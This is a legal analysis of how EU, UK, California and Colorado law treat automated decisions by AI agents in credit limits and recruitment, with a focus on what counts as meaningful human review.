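The analyst formally decides at the fifth step. If she confirms almost every case on the list, however, the estimate at the second step in effect determines the outcome, and a court could treat that estimate as the decision.

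The company could reply that SCHUFA concerned a score that one organisation calculated and another used. Here the company does both, so it can explain the score itself and the gap in protection that worried the Court does not arise. This distinction is reasonable but probably doesn't help the company much, because under the guidelines the analyst's click would count as a token gesture, making the final reduction a solely automated decision anyway. The distinction matters more if the company buys scores from an outside agency that decides for itself how to use personal data. The agency may then be making its own Article 22 decision, for which it would need a separate exception.

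A high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is meaningless. An analyst who confirms 980 of 1,000 recommendations may be inattentive, or the recommendations may be good. The company could find out by planting twenty wrong recommendations in a test, much like the forced errors that the Spanish AI agency recommends. If she catches eighteen, she is clearly looking at the cases, but the company should assume that the agent decides if she catches only two. The company could also have her record her own view of some cases before she sees the score.

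It also matters whether the analyst reads the customer's file or only the agent's summary. If she reads only the summary, she judges the agent's recommendation on facts the agent selected. The summary may omit that the customer's income fell because she was on parental leave and that she returned to work last week. An analyst who can open the file, and sometimes does, has a stronger claim to have considered all the relevant data.

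An early filter can also decide cases that never reach a person. If the company's recruitment agent passes 50 of 500 applicants to a recruiter, the agent alone has rejected the other 450, however carefully she chooses among the 50. The credit agent's list is different because customers who are not on it keep their limits, so a person who reviews everyone on the list sees every reduction. To stay outside Article 22, the company would need a person to consider the applicants the recruitment agent leaves out and the customers the credit agent lists.

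Nobody has to approve the agent's first step, although other GDPR rules govern whether the agent may read the transactions. The company should look for the step after which the outcome rarely changes, and make sure a person can still change the outcome from that step on.

### The explanation the company owes

Under Article 15, people subject to an Article 22 decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ordered the agency to give her information, but she could not get the order enforced. The court handling enforcement then asked the Court of Justice how much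 the agency had to disclose.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see.

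For the credit agent, an explanation might be that the company lowered the customer's limit because she had missed two payments since June, and that it would not have done so had she missed only one. The word "actually" is a difficulty for agents built on language models, because a model can write a plausible reason for a reduction afterwards that may not describe what led to it. The company would be safer if the agent gathered the data and a fixed scoring rule set the limit, since an employee could then rerun the rule with one figure changed.

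In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering applicants who asked why automated systems had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit. The maximum GDPR fine for breaching data subjects' rights, including those under Article 22, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Applying Article 22 to the credit limits

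The company must first decide whether a reduction significantly affects the customer. Cutting an unused limit from €5,000 to €4,800 probably does not, but a cut that makes her rent payment fail probably does. The European guidelines give an example of a harmful automated decision, in which a card company lowers a customer's limit because of how other people in her area shop. Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggests that small sums do not rule out Article 22, as the case proceeded on the assumption that the article covered the refusal of a €10 contract. The company could let the agent act alone on small cuts, say those under 10% of the limit that do not bring it below the current balance. Counsel should check this threshold against the customers' circumstances, because €200 is minor for some people and pays for a month's food for others.

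For reductions that are significant, the design determines whether Article 22 applies.

| Design | Does Article 22 apply? | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lowers the limit, and the customer can ask for a review | Yes | An exception, the safeguards and an explanation |
| The agent lowers the limit, and an analyst checks every case the next day | Yes, because the limit fell before she looked | The same, although her checks will correct some errors early |
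| The agent recommends, and an analyst confirms nearly everything without opening the file | Probably | The same, or a better review |
| The agent recommends, and an analyst with the file, enough time and authority decides before the limit changes | Probably not, unless she still follows the score almost every time | Records that show what she considered |

A company that chooses one of the first two designs needs an exception, and none of the available exceptions fits easily. The contract exception is the obvious candidate, because a lender has to manage its risk while the agreement runs. But "necessary" has a narrow meaning in the guidelines, and the test includes whether a less intrusive method would work. According to the guidelines, volume can make human review impractical, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. The company in this report's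 example would need only about four reviewers, and an authority might well ask why it did not hire them.

The exception for decisions authorised by law depends on the country. A law that requires lenders to assess creditworthiness does not necessarily authorise them to do it without a person, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about the German provision on scoring. Consent must be explicit and freely given, so a clause buried in the card agreement is not enough. Customers can also withdraw consent. The company would probably have to offer a human decision to anyone who refuses, and customers who expect a lower limit have little reason to agree.

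Transaction data creates a further risk under paragraph 4. Payments to a pharmacy, a church or a trade union can reveal sensitive information, and an agent that looks freely for signs of financial trouble may use them. The company can prevent this by removing those categories of payment from the data the agent receives. This is a simple policy-level control, and it does not depend on an analyst noticing the problem.

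Credit law may require a person even where Article 22 does not. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to human intervention where a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if it is not solely automated. Lenders must assess creditworthiness before making a credit agreement and before significantly increasing the amount of credit. Counsel can advise whether national law extends the right to human intervention to reductions in credit.

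For this company, it seems safer to have a person do a real review of each significant reduction before it takes effect and let the agent handle small ones. A lender with a hundred times as many cases would have a stronger argument for using the contract exception and more reason to build a good appeal process. The answers may differ in Britain, where Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22.

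### The proposed amendment

The necessity test may become easier to meet, because the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025. The amendment is in the Digital Omnibus package's data proposal, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists as COM(2025) 837. The AI part of the package has already changed the dates in the AI Act, but the data proposal is not yet law.

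The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces the European Commission's wording. The new paragraph would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that such decisions are allowed *only where* one of the three exceptions applies. This changes less than it seems to, because the Court already read the article as a prohibition with exceptions in SCHUFA. The more important change is to the contract exception, which would apply even if a person could have taken the decision. The example company could then rely on that exception without explaining why it had not hired four analysts, although it would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. The proposal replaces only paragraphs 1 and 2, so the right to human intervention would remain.

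EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. Its paper *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and says the proposal would weaken it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes the apparent removal of the changes from the Council's first compromise. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the opposite complaint. It warns that companies would not know whether they must count human decision-making among the alternatives they compare, so authorities might keep their strict reading. It also objects that the Council's second compromise hardly differs from the present article.

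According to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, the Council's draft had restored the "right not to be subject" by May. The clarification about contracts survived only in recital 38, which gives a company less certainty than the article itself would. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the clarification in that recital. Under it, the fact that a person could make a decision does not prevent a company from automating it.

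Barczentewicz, who favours the reform, also objects to the May draft's plan for the EDPB to issue guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. He notes that in February 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed, in WhatsApp Ireland v EDPB, that companies can challenge the EDPB's binding decisions in the EU courts. But guidelines are not binding, and courts generally will not review them. A company that disagreed with the new criteria would probably have to wait for an authority to apply them in its case, and then contest that decision.

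The Council of the EU dropped the proposal from its agenda in late June after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Counsel should check Article 22 and recital 38 in the October text, since the earlier drafts changed several times.

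Parliament still had no position on 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and on cookies and similar technologies, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. A company that puts a credit agent into service before then has to comply with Article 22 as it stands, including the narrow reading of "necessary".

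## UK data protection law: review every decision, or add safeguards afterwards

In the UK, a company can usually let an AI system make significant decisions about people without anyone approving them, if it explains each decision to the person affected and lets them challenge it. If a human takes a meaningful part in every decision, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. The regulator's view is that writing the system's policy in advance does not count as taking part, so a company that relies on such a policy for control must still explain each decision and let people challenge it.

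These rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with these articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as regulator, and a board took over the responsibilities that one commissioner had held. The regulator's role and powers stayed the same, according to DCMS's government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's publications still use the abbreviation ICO.

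### What the four articles do

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision is based on profiling, because a reviewer may not be able to explain or challenge a complicated profile.

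Article 22B restricts some automated decisions, and Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant ones. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that settle whether a person is meaningfully involved in particular kinds of case, or that add safeguards. Counsel should check for such regulations, since they would take precedence over the regulator's guidance.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under EU law, the example company struggled to find an exception for its credit agent, because the decision had to be "necessary" for the contract. In Britain it generally needs no exception. It still needs a lawful basis, as it does for any use of personal data. It can rely on its legitimate interests if it has weighed them against the effect on customers,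 but not on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance without requiring this weighing.

The prohibition survives for the sensitive data that the law calls special category data. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, a company can automate it only in three situations:

- the person has explicitly consented, and her consent is the only basis for the decision;
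- a contract with her makes the decision necessary, and a substantial public interest condition applies;
- a law requires or authorises the decision, and one of the same public interest conditions applies.

These public interest conditions are a list of purposes in UK law, such as preventing fraud. The restriction matters in recruitment because a CV may mention a trade union post or a year off for cancer treatment. An agent that reads the whole CV and counts the missing year against the applicant may have based its decision partly on health data. None of the three situations is likely to help the employer, because an applicant who fears losing the job if she refuses can hardly consent freely, and few employers could show a substantial public interest in rejecting people automatically. The company would do better to remove such details before the agent sees the CV, or to have a person decide.

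### Why a policy written in advance does not count as involvement

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. One chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
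- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and the company should record what they did. Spot checks are not enough. If a recruiter examines 45 of 450 proposed rejections and finds nothing wrong, the other 405 are still solely automated because nobody took part in those decisions.

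Human involvement must also come before the company applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. An analyst who checks credit reductions the next day is too late, as under EU law. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. A person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome, so there is no meaningful involvement.

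Designing or building the system does not count as meaningful human involvement either. Designers finish their work long before the system decides about anyone, so they cannot alter a particular result. This is the draft's most direct statement on policy-level control. A manager may write careful criteria, limits and escalation rules for the recruitment agent and still have no part in rejecting any particular applicant. Only the cases that those rules send to a recruiter can have meaningful human involvement.

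The wording of Article 22A favours the ICO's reading, because it concerns involvement in taking "the decision", and a manager who tests only a sample learns very little about an applicant outside it. A company could still contest that reading. The article does not expressly require individual review, and a manager who sets the criteria, tests a sample and then approves a day's rejections as a batch has arguably influenced all of them.

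The five criteria leave more room for argument than the rule on timing. The regulator's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) mentions in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft uses "should" for the criteria and "must" for the timing. A company may therefore be able to defend an unusual but effective form of review, but not if its reviewers start work after the decision has taken effect.

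Losing the argument also has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, because the company would have to add safeguards but would not need to find an exception. If it is unsure whether its reviewers do enough, it can offer the safeguards anyway. Safeguards are not enough when the decision involves special category data, because the law may then forbid automating it at all.

The draft is similarly cautious about which decisions are significant. The example company might want to exempt small cuts in credit limits from the safeguards. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to all similar decisions unless a company is confident that it can identify the people whom the decision would seriously affect.

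### When the system only applies a simple rule

The draft leaves some room for policy-level control, because a system that applies a simple rule that a person has set may not be making a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a payment system that turns down a card because the business decided in advance which cards it accepts. The system only carries out that decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system does make decisions, because it evaluates people, using their letting history, ratings and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent expensive properties.

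An employer might argue that its recruitment agent is like the card machine, because people wrote the policy and the agent only applies it. The strength of this argument depends on what the policy leaves for the agent to judge. The assessments below are an interpretation of the draft, which does not discuss these rules.

| Rule in the agent's policy | What the agent has to judge | Does the exception fit? |
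|---|---|---|
| Reject anyone who answers "no" to "Do you have a forklift licence?" | Nothing | Probably |
| Reject anyone whose CV does not show a forklift licence | Whether a phrase in the CV refers to the licence | Doubtful |
| Reject anyone without enough relevant experience | What is relevant, and how much is enough | No |
| Reject anyone with a suitability score below 60 | The score | No |

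A precise formula is not enough to make a rule simple. In the last rule, a person chose the number 60 and the agent has no discretion over it, but the score itself is an evaluation of the applicant. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, treats such scores as profiling even where the recruiter set the weight of each quality.

For vaguer rules, the company could ask whether two clerks given the same policy and application would always reach the same answer. If they could reasonably disagree about what counts as "relevant experience", the agent is making a judgement when it decides that point. A forty-page policy full of such terms leaves more to the agent's judgement than a one-line rule does, even if managers wrote the policy carefully.

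Even the licence rule, the first in the table, may not count as a simple rule, because it decides whether someone gets a job, whereas the payment-card rule concerns cards. The ICO does say that employers may in some scenarios use algorithms to filter by "predetermined and specific criteria", which supports treating the licence rule as simple. Another example in the draft weakens that support. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO says this decision is not solely automated because the manager took part, and does not suggest that counting late arrivals would have been a simple rule anyway.

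An employer that wants to use the exception should put the question on the application form and have ordinary software apply the rule, rather than a language model that interprets CVs. The employer remains responsible for the rule. A licence requirement for an office job could discriminate against applicants with some disabilities, and a rigid rule can expose a public body to judicial review.

### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

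UK law uses "human involvement" and "human intervention" for different stages. Human involvement takes place while the decision is being made and determines whether Articles 22A to 22D apply. If they do, human intervention is one of the safeguards the company must provide. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, describes intervention as a case-by-case review of a solely automated decision, requested by the person it affects and carried out by someone who can change it.

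The safeguards in Article 22C require the company to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions.

The first of these takes the most work, because the company must give the information to everyone, including people who never complain. A privacy notice that describes the system in general terms is not enough. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant may need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered, which risk factors the system identified and what it decided. At the same time, the company should explain how to challenge the decision. If the recruitment agent rejects 450 people, the company needs to give each of them an accurate explanation of their own decision, not just a standard email about the high number of applications.

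The ICO recommends a system with an audit trail of the main decision points and the factors considered at each. This favours agents that record their reasons as they work and apply simple criteria. It is much easier to explain that an applicant lacked a required qualification than to explain why a model gave her 54 points out of 100.

Human intervention after a decision requires a reviewer with much the same authority and training as someone who takes part before it. The reviewer should have all the facts the system used and consider anything new that the person affected sends. Spot checks do not satisfy this safeguard, because the person affected has a right to intervention on request, and the company starts spot checks itself.

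The company must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. It can take two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several. It should also track the results, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. If reviewers overturn five of the first twenty rejections that applicants contest, the company has good reason to recheck the uncontested rejections too.

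### What the ICO found at employers

The ICO studied how employers apply these distinctions. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers who volunteered to take part between March 2025 and January 2026. It also drew on research into public attitudes and on its earlier audits of companies that make or supply recruitment tools.

The evidence the ICO saw indicated that the employers were in practice using their tools to make solely automated decisions, although most thought the tools only supported decisions. Employers generally told hiring managers to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who went forward, and considered this meaningful human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or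 answers of low-scoring candidates.

One case study describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated, even though she clicked the button and could have read every answer. A single recruitment round can therefore combine careful human decisions to accept some candidates with solely automated decisions to reject others.

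In a contrasting example, a tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult material such as CVs, and then decides whether each candidate progresses. Both employers use a score and have a person make the final click, but only this recruiter considers the case of a low-scoring candidate.

The study does not show how common the problem is. Its roughly 30 volunteers are not a representative sample, and the ICO does not say how many employers' reviews fell short. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, so the study may understate the problem. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they fully automated rejections.

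Official figures probably understate how many UK businesses use automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), its draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using it. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement and companies class them as "decision support". But the employers in the recruitment study used the same description for tools that in effect made decisions alone.

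### Two lawful routes for the job applicants

The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate or automate decisions and apply the safeguards. An employer may think it has chosen the first option, but if its managers only skim the low scores, it is making automated decisions without offering candidates the safeguards.

Suppose 500 people apply to the example company for one job and its agent proposes to reject 450. On the first route, a recruiter considers all 500, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. The agent can still summarise the applications and recommend an outcome, but the recruiter needs the original answers, enough time and the authority to disagree. The company could show her the applications in random order, or hide the scores until she has formed a first view, so that she does not focus only on the green candidates. It should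 also hold the rejection emails until she has finished.

On the second route, the agent rejects the 450 and the company sends each of them an explanation and a way to challenge the result. If 20 people ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take ten hours in total. The company saves time, but it has to build a system that produces reliable explanations, and it needs trained reviewers who can reopen a case. It also needs a lawful basis and will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

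The second route has a practical weakness in recruitment. Even if the company replies within the one-month limit, an appeal may succeed too late to help the applicant because someone else has taken the job. The ICO says the process should depend partly on how far people can still reverse or reduce a decision's effects within a given time. The company could therefore send rejections early, set a short period for challenges, and wait to appoint anyone until it has dealt with them.

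The company can also combine the two routes. A recruiter could choose carefully among the 50 applicants the agent puts forward, while the other 450 receive the safeguards. This looks lawful, because the draft's test for human involvement applies to each decision separately. It would probably be the cheapest arrangement for a large employer, but applicants the agent wrongly rejects would have to complain to get the mistake corrected.

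For a single vacancy with 500 applicants, 25 hours of review seem reasonable if they avoid the explanations and appeals. An employer with 100,000 applications a year would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time recruiters, and people who read applications all day may start to skim. It may then be more honest to automate the decisions with good safeguards than to claim a review that recruiters barely carry out. If the company also recruits in the EU, it cannot simply use the same design there, because safeguards alone do not make an automated rejection lawful under Article 22 of the EU GDPR.

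### The unfinished guidance and the ICO's questions about agents

The articles are binding law, but the ICO's guidance on them is still a draft, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. The draft's introductory page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), keeps the previous version available until the new one is final, although the previous version explains an article that no longer applies. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The details may change, but waiting would be risky for employers. The ICO already expects them to review their recruitment tools in light of its findings, and it regards the new definition as clarifying its long-standing position that a token gesture is not enough.

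The draft guidance will inform a forthcoming statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO (2026) included the code and dedicated guidance on AI agents in the 2026/27 plan it sent to the government in May. Rijo explains that the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

The call for evidence on AI agents, which will also inform the code, ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The 37-page document covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawful processing. For each theme, it describes the difficulty, what the ICO expects and what evidence the ICO wants. It creates no new duties. Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence on these themes, five of them on automated decisions, in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

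One of those five concerns how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages. The draft guidance does not deal with this properly. Its examples generally have one system, one output and one person who may or may not review it. But an agent may extract facts from a CV, pass them to a second agent for scoring and have a third write the rejection. A recruiter who approves the last step may be too late to have any real influence on the decision. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered the score behind the formal decision, not just the decision itself. UK courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

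Other requests concern records that would help answer the same question, such as tamper-evident logs of which agent took each action, and summaries of what an agent did and whose data it used. With such a log, the example company could show at which step an applicant dropped out and whether a person had seen her application by then. The company will have to account for that result itself, since the ICO's position in *AdTech 3.0* is that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility to an agent.

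## California and Colorado: human review as a way out of the rules or as an appeal

From 1 January 2027, a company that uses an AI system to make important decisions about Californians can stay outside the state's rules on automated decisions by having a person take a real part in each decision. If the system decides alone, the company must tell people beforehand and usually let them either opt out or appeal to a person. Colorado's new statute takes effect the same day, but human review does not exempt a company from it. Under that statute, a person's main role is to reconsider a decision when someone it went against asks for a review.

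### What California covers

California's rules are part of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy law. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) gives their effective date as 1 January 2026, but businesses have longer to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Under section 7200 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions before 1 January 2027 must comply by that date. A business that starts later must comply from its first such decision.

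The regulations apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The definition does not mention AI, so a simple scoring formula or a spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces the person who would otherwise decide.

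A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay. Work includes hiring, promotion, demotion, dismissal and contract work. Advertising does not count as a significant decision.

For the example company, rejecting job applicants is clearly a significant decision. Lowering a credit limit is less certain, because the definition refers to providing or denying credit and a small cut does not obviously do either. Counsel should also check whether the CCPA covers the data, because it exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that may include most of what a lender holds on its borrowers. The invoice agent may also make significant decisions when it handles invoices from individuals. A freelance translator is a consumer, unlike a steel supplier, and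 refusing her invoice may mean deciding her pay for an assignment.

### What the person has to do

Under section 7001(e), human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions. She must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

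A recruiter who sees only an applicant's score of 54 out of 100 does not meet the second condition, even if she understands the score well. A trainee who reads every CV but has to follow the agent's ranking does not meet the third. Control at the policy level does not count as human involvement here either, because a manager who wrote the agent's criteria but never looks at an applicant has not reviewed any output.

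The test does not specify when the review must happen, whereas the UK regulator's draft guidance expressly requires meaningful involvement before the decision takes effect. A company might therefore argue, though weakly, that an analyst who can restore a credit limit the next morning has the authority to "change" the decision. The definition covers decisions the business *makes* without human involvement, and by the next morning the business has already made this one. The regulations also have a separate provision for appeals after the decision, which would serve little purpose if any later review were enough to avoid the rules.

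### Notice, access and opting out

A company without a qualifying reviewer has three main duties.

The company must notify people before it uses the technology on them. The notice must state the specific purpose ("to make a significant decision" is too vague), the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how the company uses that output. It must also explain people's rights and what happens to those who opt out. The company may leave out trade secrets.

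In California, the company must explain a decision to a rejected applicant only if she requests access. The explanation must say in plain language how the system processed her information, what the output was and how that output led to the decision. UK law requires an explanation for everyone who receives a significant automated decision, whether or not they ask.

The company must also offer people at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one of these must be a form behind a clearly labelled link. If someone opts out before the processing starts, the company may not start it. If she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days and pass her request on to any suppliers that process her data with the same technology. It must generally wait a year before asking her to reconsider.

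### Replacing the opt-out with an appeal

A company does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output and analyse it with the other relevant information, much as she would if she were reviewing it before a decision. She must also consider anything the person appealing sends her. The notice must explain how to appeal, and appealing must take few steps.

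Suppose the credit agent checks 20,000 Californian customers a month and proposes to lower 1,000 limits, and that the CCPA covers the data. An analyst needs three minutes for an ordinary case and half an hour for an appeal. If 2% of all customers opt out and 3% of those with a lower limit appeal, the company's choices look like this:

| The company's choice | When a person takes part | Analyst's time per month | Duties under the automated decision rules |
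|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst decides on every reduction | Before each of the 1,000 reductions | 50 hours | None |
| The agent decides, and customers can opt out | Before any reduction, but only for the 400 who opted out | 20 hours | Notice, opt-out and access |
| The agent decides, and customers can appeal | After the decision, for the 30 who appeal | 15 hours | Notice, appeal and access |

The numbers are invented, but an appeal may generally cost less than an opt-out because people normally appeal only when they have lost something, while any customer can opt out, including the many whose limits the agent would never have changed. The appeal is worse for a customer whose rent payment fails before she learns of the reduction. Advance notice would lower that risk if the company also heard appeals before the reduction took effect.

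California might not require a person to be involved at any stage of recruitment. A business can refuse both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and pay, but neither exception covers promotion, demotion or dismissal.

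The example company could therefore let its agent reject 450 of 500 Californian applicants alone, with only a notice and explanations on request. It would need evidence that the agent really does identify people who can do the job. It should also look closely at the word "solely". The regulations exclude an interest in unionising or in finding another job from "performance at work", so an agent that marks applicants down because they seem likely to leave soon probably falls outside the exception. (California does reserve some decisions to a person in a separate law on health insurance.)

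### The argument over the definition

California's first formal proposal, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, meaning technology whose output is a key factor in the person's decision. A lender whose analyst relied on a score would have had to comply even if the analyst studied every file.

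CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave feedback, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's board unanimously approved the narrower text in July 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The law firm Faegre Drinker also calls the final definition relatively narrow. The agency removed references to AI from the text as well. One commenter feared that companies would then claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt, but the agency replied that the rules can apply to AI whether or not they mention it.

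There is a reasonable case for narrowing the definition. Under the wider definition, a company that paid for careful human review would have faced much the same obligations as one that automated everything, so it would have had less reason to keep its reviewers. People would also have received notices about many tools that only helped a person decide.

But the narrower definition gives companies a reason to appoint reviewers who do very little. An article in the National Law Review correctly points out that an organisation with sufficient human involvement can avoid "burdensome compliance activities", but managers may take this to mean that they only need to put a person at the end of the process. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study did that, and it was often not enough.

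As written, the three conditions rule out a token reviewer. The regulations suggest that a company's notice, in explaining how the company uses the output, may include the role of a person whose part in the decision falls short of the test. However, a company that wrongly believes its reviewers qualify will not send a notice. The rejected applicant then does not know that an agent scored her and has no reason to complain. The agency would have to find the problem through an audit or a tip from an employee. How well it will do so is unknown because the duties have not yet begun. A company that relies on its reviewers should keep records that would convince an auditor, such as which files the reviewers opened and how often they disagreed with the agent.

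### What happened to Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state AI laws in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

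A lawsuit by the AI company xAI makes that date slightly less certain. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that the pending suit could delay the new Act. xAI brought the suit against the 2024 law, and enforcement was on hold because of it, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The state attorney general's draft rules of 6 October still kept the January date. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, says the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. It objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general later, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

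### A reviewer does not take a company outside Colorado's Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, a home, insurance or healthcare. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This is close to the wider definition that California abandoned. If an analyst studies every file and often overrules the agent, California's rules don't apply to the company, but Colorado's still do if the agent's score influenced her decision.

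The Colorado Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, so the company would have to reduce what the system does to stay outside the Act. A recruitment agent that lists each applicant's qualifications is probably excluded, but one that adds a suitability score is probably covered.

The attorney general has to decide what counts as a trivial factor. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes a low and a high threshold that the attorney general's office put forward in August. Crenshaw wants the office to narrow a presumption of material influence in the October draft, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

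A company covered by the Act must give notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send that person a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also explain the person's rights, which include correcting wrong data and asking for human review. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Colorado gives no right to opt out.

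Colorado's Act defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than California does. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the training to review it. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and she must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. An analyst's review would not meet this definition if she read only the agent's summary of a customer's transactions when she could have opened the transactions themselves.

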